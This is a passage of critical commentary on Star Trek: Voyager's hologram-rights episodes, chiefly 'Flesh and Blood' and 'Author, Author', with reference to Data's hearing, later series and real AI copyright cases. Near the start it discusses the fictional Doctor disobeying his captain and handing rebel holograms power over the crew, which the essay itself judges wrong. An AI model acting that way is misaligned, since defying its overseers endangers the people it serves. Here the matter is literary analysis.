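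Much of this is persuasive, because nobody on Voyager ever tells the Doctor he was right to be horrified by what the Hirogen had done. But his last answer to Iden can also be read more narrowly. Iden expects his loyalty because they are both holograms, and by now Iden has murdered two strangers because of the same idea. The Doctor can refuse that loyalty and still care what happens to other holograms.

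He was right, then, to believe the rebels and argue for them, and wrong to give them power over Voyager's crew.

### Should Janeway have punished him?

When the Doctor says that he has abused his freedom, Janeway suggests that he may have become "as fallible as those of us who are made of flesh and blood". She tells him to write a report and takes no further action. DeCandido considers the Doctor's conduct at least as bad as that of Tom Paris, the ship's pilot, in "Thirty Days". Paris also defied orders for another people's cause, and Janeway demoted him and confined him to a cell for a month.

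Some of DeCandido's readers pointed out that Voyager has no other doctor and may need him outside sickbay. One proposed confining him to sickbay but leaving him the emitter for emergencies. DeCandido agrees that such a restriction would be close to imprisonment, but rejects the idea that the Doctor should be spared it for being who he is, since Paris was also being true to himself.

TV Tropes makes the more basic objection that Janeway undercuts the claim that the Doctor is a person by letting him off, because a person, unlike a machine, can be blamed for what he does. Oshiro found the scene uncomfortable for a related reason, because Janeway seems to blame herself for having allowed the Doctor to become his own person.

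Davenport defends Janeway by citing an earlier case. In "Retrospect", the Doctor's biased investigation led to an innocent man's death, and he wanted to reset his program to avoid living with it, but Janeway refused. Davenport thinks that living with his actions is again the right penalty, though he might have belonged in the brig. Davenport is also glad that Janeway doesn't use the Doctor's holographic nature against him.

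Janeway does treat the Doctor as a person when she remarks on fallibility, so TV Tropes overstates the contradiction. People can forgive someone they hold responsible. But Paris was no less fallible than the Doctor, and she gives no good reason for treating the two so differently. She would have recognised the Doctor's personhood more clearly by confining him to sickbay for a month than she did by being kind.

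### Rewriting the stored holograms

Kejal and Donik plan to adjust the programs of the rebels left in the database. Epsicokhan asks whether reducing a thinking program back to a more rudimentary one would be like a forced lobotomy. Mooney worries about Weiss in particular, who enjoys killing, and wonders whether rewriting him would amount to killing him.

Whether a reprogrammed Weiss would still be the same person depends on the changes. Taking away his capacity for pain would leave him recognisably himself, and he would probably be grateful. Erasing his memories of the hunts would remove most of his past. His love of violence is the hardest case, because it makes him dangerous but is also a large part of his character. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, an article on machine ethics in *Star Trek*, treats the ethical subroutines of characters such as the Doctor as a machine's version of a conscience.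 Donik could perhaps give Weiss similar subroutines. A Weiss who remembered everything and now regretted it might be the same man reformed, but if he no longer understood why he had been angry, it would be more accurate to say that Donik had replaced him.

Janeway had faced this problem before in "Latent Image", a fifth-season episode in which the Doctor breaks down over having saved one patient, a friend, instead of another. The recap *Latent Image* (2021) describes how Torres is ready to rewrite his program a second time, until Janeway decides that he is a person and should have the chance to work through it, as anyone else in the crew would. In "Flesh and Blood" she lets two people leave with a database full of minds they plan to alter, apparently without asking whether the holograms will have any say.

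Kejal has a better claim to decide than Janeway or Donik, because she is one of the holograms and knows what they went through. She also gave up violence without being reprogrammed, after Torres had worked and argued with her. She and Donik could restart the others one at a time and try to persuade them in the same way before changing any code, although they would be wise to be ready to deactivate Weiss.

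## How does the episode fit Voyager's longer argument about hologram rights?

Kejal and Donik never appear in *Voyager* again, so viewers don't learn what happened to the stored holograms. But the series returned to hologram rights less than five months later in "Author, Author", in which the Doctor takes legal action over a novel. By then the series' writers had been exploring the subject for six years, mostly through the Doctor.

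### Before "Flesh and Blood"

In "Eye of the Needle" (1995), the crew still treat the Doctor as equipment. His assistant, Kes, complains to Janeway, who has been thinking of having him reprogrammed because people find him rude. Kes objects that he is self-aware and able to learn. Janeway answers that he was programmed to be, which is more or less the doubt that decides his court case in 2001. She still goes to see him and gives him some control over his own off switch, which is his first right, though he has it only as a favour from her.

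In "Revulsion" (1997), the Doctor and Torres meet Dejaren, a hologram who did the dirty jobs on an alien ship and has already murdered the entire crew, who confined and abused him. The Doctor is delighted to meet another hologram and is slow to see the danger. Dejaren finds living bodies disgusting and attacks Torres, who destroys him. His story closely resembles Iden's, including the Doctor's misplaced trust and the threat to Torres, but Dejaren has no followers and no plan for a life without organics.

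*Voyager* next takes up the Doctor's mind in "Latent Image" (1999), where he discovers that Janeway erased his memory of the choice between two patients that caused his first breakdown. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* treats the erasure as a sign of how little control he has over himself. It also interprets his later outburst, in which he tells the crew to go ahead and reprogram him, as a desire for a say in his own future. That seems generous, since he is in the middle of a second breakdown and sounds desperate. The important change is in Janeway, who says "We gave him a soul" and wonders whether the crew have any right to take it back.

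In "Body and Soul", which aired two weeks before "Flesh and Blood", the Lokirrim are at war with their former photonic servants and seize any hologram they find, so the Doctor hides in Seven of Nine's Borg implants and controls her body. Earl Green, in his episode guide at theLogBook.com, thinks the talk of warlike holograms sets up "Flesh and Blood". But viewers hear about the photonic revolt almost entirely from the Lokirrim, whereas "Flesh and Blood" shows its rebels and lets them explain themselves, at least until Iden's crimes take over the second half.

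### The Doctor's novel

"Author, Author" first aired on 18 April 2001 and grew out of a book that Robert Picardo had pitched, according to Mooney's review at The M0vie Blog. In the episode, Voyager now has a live link to Earth for eleven minutes a day, and the Doctor uses his turn to call a publisher, Ardon Broht, about a holodeck novel called *Photons Be Free*.

The player takes the part of a medical hologram on the starship *Vortex*, whose crew closely resemble Voyager's. Captain Jenkins shoots a badly injured crewman so that the hologram can treat an officer with mild concussion. The hologram's mobile emitter is a heavy backpack, and in the last chapter the crew take his program apart. DeCandido points out that many of Voyager's crew did treat the Doctor badly in the early years, and regrets that the story never acknowledges Kes, who always treated him as a person.

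Janeway asks the Doctor whether he feels oppressed. He says he doesn't, and that he wrote the novel for other holograms. He had learned in the sixth-season episode "Life Line" that Starfleet had reassigned hundreds of medical holograms of his model, the Mark One, to menial work. He calls them his brothers, according to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*.

In his last exchange with Iden, the Doctor denied being one of Iden's own. He probably didn't mean that he was a crew member who owed nothing to other holograms, because a few months later he risked his friendships for holograms he had mostly never met. He seems to have rejected Iden's idea of kinship while still feeling a kinship with other holograms.

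The crew are hurt by how the novel portrays them. Paris replaces it with a parody about a lecherous doctor with a comb-over, and Neelix persuades the Doctor to revise the original. But Broht has already released the draft, and people are playing it in thousands of holosuites (commercial holodecks). Broht refuses to withdraw it because a hologram has no rights under the law of the Federation, the union of planets that includes Earth.

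### The hearing and the mine

A Federation arbitrator hears the case over the daily link. Broht compares the Doctor to a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's food. Tuvok, Voyager's Vulcan security chief, replies that he has never encountered a replicator that could compose music, paint landscapes or perform microsurgery.

Tuvok argues for the Doctor's rights as an artist. The crew also argue more broadly that he is an individual, partly because he disobeyed Janeway to help the Hirogen's holograms. His worst act in "Flesh and Blood" thus counts in his favour, since a replicator couldn't change sides. Janeway now tells him that he has the same rights as everyone else in her crew. One of Epsicokhan's readers guesses that she had finally taken in what happened in the earlier episode.

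The arbitrator accepts that the Doctor shows intelligence, creativity, ambition and "even fallibility". He can't tell whether these traits are real or the Doctor is only programmed to simulate them, and says, "To be honest, I don't know." He therefore declines to rule that the Doctor is a person, but he extends the legal definition of an artist to include him and orders Broht to recall every copy.

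Gizmodo, in a ranking of *Star Trek*'s trial episodes, asks how somebody can be an artist without being a person. The question is fair because the Twelfth Guarantee, the law Tuvok relies on, defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. The arbitrator stretches the definition to include the Doctor rather than finding that he already met it. This is logically untidy, though courts do sometimes settle the dispute in front of them and leave a larger question for later.

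One of Epsicokhan's readers raises a problem that the hearing barely addresses. If the Doctor's talents come from his original programming, the novel might belong to Lewis Zimmerman, the engineer who designed him. But Zimmerman didn't design him to write novels, and people who teach a writer to read don't receive the writer's royalties.

The last scene takes place four months later on an asteroid, where hundreds of Mark Ones are mining dilithium, the crystal that starship engines need. They all have the Doctor's face, and one recommends *Photons Be Free* to another. DeCandido finds it ridiculous that a civilisation with this technology mines with pickaxes, and several of Epsicokhan's readers agree.

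The scene makes little engineering sense, but it makes the legal problem harder. Unlike the Nuu'Bari labourers in "Flesh and Blood", the miners started with the same program as the Doctor, and they recommend fiction to each other. If he became a person through years of experience and friendship, hundreds of other holograms could do the same, and Starfleet has put them where they get very little of either.

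Critics disagree about how much the episode achieves. Mooney finds it "very calculated and very cold", a collection of familiar *Star Trek* gestures with little substance. Epsicokhan, who gave it four stars in Jammer's Reviews, considers the limited ruling realistic and sees signs of a coming revolution among the miners, as in "Flesh and Blood". He was content to leave the story there even if the series never showed what came next. *Voyager* ended five weeks later without showing it.

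### The precedent of Data

The earlier *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989) includes a similar hearing. A scientist, Bruce Maddox, wants to take the android officer Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data refuses, and the judge, Phillipa Louvois, has to decide whether Starfleet owns him. Data's friend William Riker has to argue against him and switches him off in court to show that he is a machine. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, defends him.

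Picard gets his best argument from a conversation with the ship's bartender, Guinan. She says that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do their dirty work, and Picard realises that she is talking about slavery. If Starfleet owns one Data, it can build thousands and need not care how any of them feels. Louvois rules that Data "has the freedom to choose", as quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*.

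DeCandido is exasperated that nobody at the Doctor's hearing mentions Data's case in "The Measure of a Man", an episode he called one of *Star Trek*'s finest hours in an earlier rewatch. Legal argument depends on precedent, and DeCandido believes that the case established Data's sentience. But Louvois refused to rule on sentience and left it to "saints and philosophers", as Amy L. Norgard (2024) points out in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*.

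Still, the precedent would have helped Tuvok argue against the comparison with a replicator. Louvois had shown that a court could protect an artificial being without first deciding what it was, and that Starfleet could not simply treat one as property.

Data also won more than the Doctor did. He can resign or refuse an operation that might kill him, while the Doctor gets control over a novel and could still be sent to the mine by Starfleet. But both rulings apply to one exceptional individual with a captain to speak for him. At the end of "Author, Author", holograms with the Doctor's face are already working in the mine as the kind of disposable labor Guinan feared androids like Data would become.

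### What revolt and the court each win

Iden's revolt quickly frees his people from the hunters, and for a while they answer to nobody. No ruling in *Star Trek* does as much for so many holograms at once. But Iden then uses their freedom to wage another war. By the end only Kejal is still free, and only because Janeway lets her go.

The court gives the Doctor less, but other people have to respect its ruling. Broht must obey it, and the next hologram who makes something original can cite it. It changes nothing for the miners unless one of them creates an original work too. The ruling also comes too late to undo much of the damage, because thousands of copies of the Doctor's holonovel have already gone out.

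Iden had no court to go to, so it would be unfair to fault him for not using one. The Hirogen regarded their prey as equipment, and the only outside authority he met was Janeway, who was helping the hunters chase him. The Doctor could use the law because he had friends who would testify and an arbitrator willing to listen. Most of his standing came from six years aboard a ship where people had gradually learned to respect him. If the Doctor had been in the mine, he would have had no more access to a court than Iden did.

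The miners try something else by passing the novel around. This might lead to a petition or a rebellion, but the episode ends before they choose. According to DeCandido, Christie Golden's novels *Homecoming* and *The Farther Shore* continue the Doctor's campaign after Voyager gets home, but they are spin-off fiction and do not bind the television series.

### Why *Star Trek* stops short of personhood

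Norgard, a classicist, thinks both judgments follow from the way *Star Trek* defines artificial beings as imitations of people and then measures them against people. The Doctor sings opera and Data paints, and their friends take this as evidence of an inner life. But a sceptic can call the same behaviour a good copy, and could say the same of any further accomplishment, so none would settle the matter.

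This explains the arbitrator's reasoning well, since he can't rule out simulation. It also makes it easier to understand why Iden rejects human art, which made him look like a fanatic in "Flesh and Blood". He doesn't want his people to spend their lives being judged as imitations. The Doctor reaches a milder version of the same idea by the end of the series. Norgard quotes him telling Janeway in "Renaissance Man" that he would once have "given anything to be flesh and blood" but now considers being a hologram far superior.

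Norgard also compares artificial beings with the Greek gods, who don't age or die and so can never quite live on equal terms with mortals. Humans fear that their creations will replace them, just as each generation of gods overthrew the last. The comparison fits the hearings less well, because the arguments there are about ownership and simulation. It fits the Hirogen's prey badly, because their ability to return after being killed only let the hunters kill them again.

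Starfleet is inconsistent about whom it respects. Norgard notes that it extends consideration to creatures resembling giant jellyfish and to the natural photonic life forms that *Voyager* met in "Bride of Chaotica!", so being made of light is evidently no obstacle to respect. Starfleet withholds that respect when people have built the being themselves and have work for it to do.

To explain why the writers left it there, Norgard cites the scholar Jessica Getman, who argues that small courtroom victories let viewers, particularly white middle-class ones, feel good about progress that the stories don't really deliver. Norgard also suggests a more charitable explanation, that prejudice is hard to remove even in a utopia. The last scene of "Author, Author" supports the charitable reading of that episode, because it deliberately undercuts the victory. Getman's criticism applies better to what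 followed, since the series left the miners where they were.

### Holograms in later series

*Star Trek: Picard* (2020–2023) opens about twenty years after *Voyager*, with artificial beings in a worse position. Android workers appear to have destroyed a shipyard, and the Federation has banned synthetic life and dismantled every active unit. Holograms are exempt, and a group of them helps run the ship that Picard hires. DeCandido finds the distinction maddening, since androids and holograms are both artificial minds and differ only in their bodies. The Federation lifts the ban at the end of the first season, but viewers learn nothing from this about the miners.

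*Star Trek: Discovery*, much of which is set before the other series, suggests an origin for the prejudice. In its second season, a hostile artificial intelligence called Control uses holograms to impersonate people. *Star Trek Discovery Explains Why Kirk and Picard Never Trust Holograms* (Tor.com, 2019) connects this with the Doctor's troubles and argues that fear of such machines led Starfleet to create what amounted to a race of sentient slaves. The theory is attractive, but nobody mentions Control at the Doctor's hearing.

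The Doctor himself does well in later series. He is an accomplished holonovelist in the animated *Star Trek: Prodigy* and teaches cadets in *Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* (2026), set some eight hundred years after *Voyager*. One of his students is SAM, short for Series Acclimation Mil, a hologram from Kasq, a world of holograms. According to *Starfleet Academy Episode 5 “Series Acclimation Mil” Turns Hologram Heartbreak* (2026), a TrekNews.net review, organic beings created her people and regarded them as slaves. After their creators left, the holograms became sentient and built their own society. They have sent SAM to find out whether they can join the wider galaxy without being enslaved again.

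Kasq is close to what Iden wanted Ha'Dara to be, a planet where holograms could live without organics. Its people gained their independence without a massacre, but only because their masters went away. They are as wary of organics as Iden was, and have responded by sending a student.

Later in the season SAM's program begins to fail, and the Doctor spends seventeen years on Kasq raising her again from childhood, while two weeks pass on Earth. He had been keeping his distance from people because he outlives everyone he loves. Norgard's point about immortality fits much better here than it did in the courtroom.

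The law is less clear. SlashFilm's *What Are Photonics?* states that "Author, Author" settled the issue of hologram rights and that the Doctor won autonomy for the labourers. This is wrong, since the arbitrator left personhood open and the labourers are still in the mine afterwards. Telltale TV's *What to Expect from Star Trek* (2026) more cautiously infers from SAM's home world that holograms have gained rights and recognition over the centuries. That is probably right in practice, as Starfleet admits one hologram as a cadet and employs another to teach her. But holding a post doesn't establish legal rights, since the Doctor was already running a sickbay when Broht compared him to a replicator.

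### In debates about real AI

Writers on real AI have used "Author, Author" mainly to discuss copyright. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* (2019) used the episode to explore how the law might treat work by machines. Lauren Busser did the same for the official *Star Trek* site in *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (2020). Busser quoted the US Copyright Office's rule against registering machine-produced work without enough human involvement, and thought that the first program to hold a copyright might not be far off.

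American courts have so far ruled the other way. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who wanted to register a picture with his AI system as its author. The court held that the law requires a human author. An important difference is that the Doctor objected to the publication himself, while Thaler acted on his machine's behalf and wanted the copyright to come to him as the machine's owner.

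*Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* uses "Latent Image" differently, to ask whether a machine with a programmed conscience might come to override that conscience. "Flesh and Blood" would suit that discussion too, since Donik made his holograms more capable without programming a conscience into them. Busser doesn't mention "Flesh and Blood", which is less relevant to copyright because Iden writes only scripture and wants everyone to have a copy.
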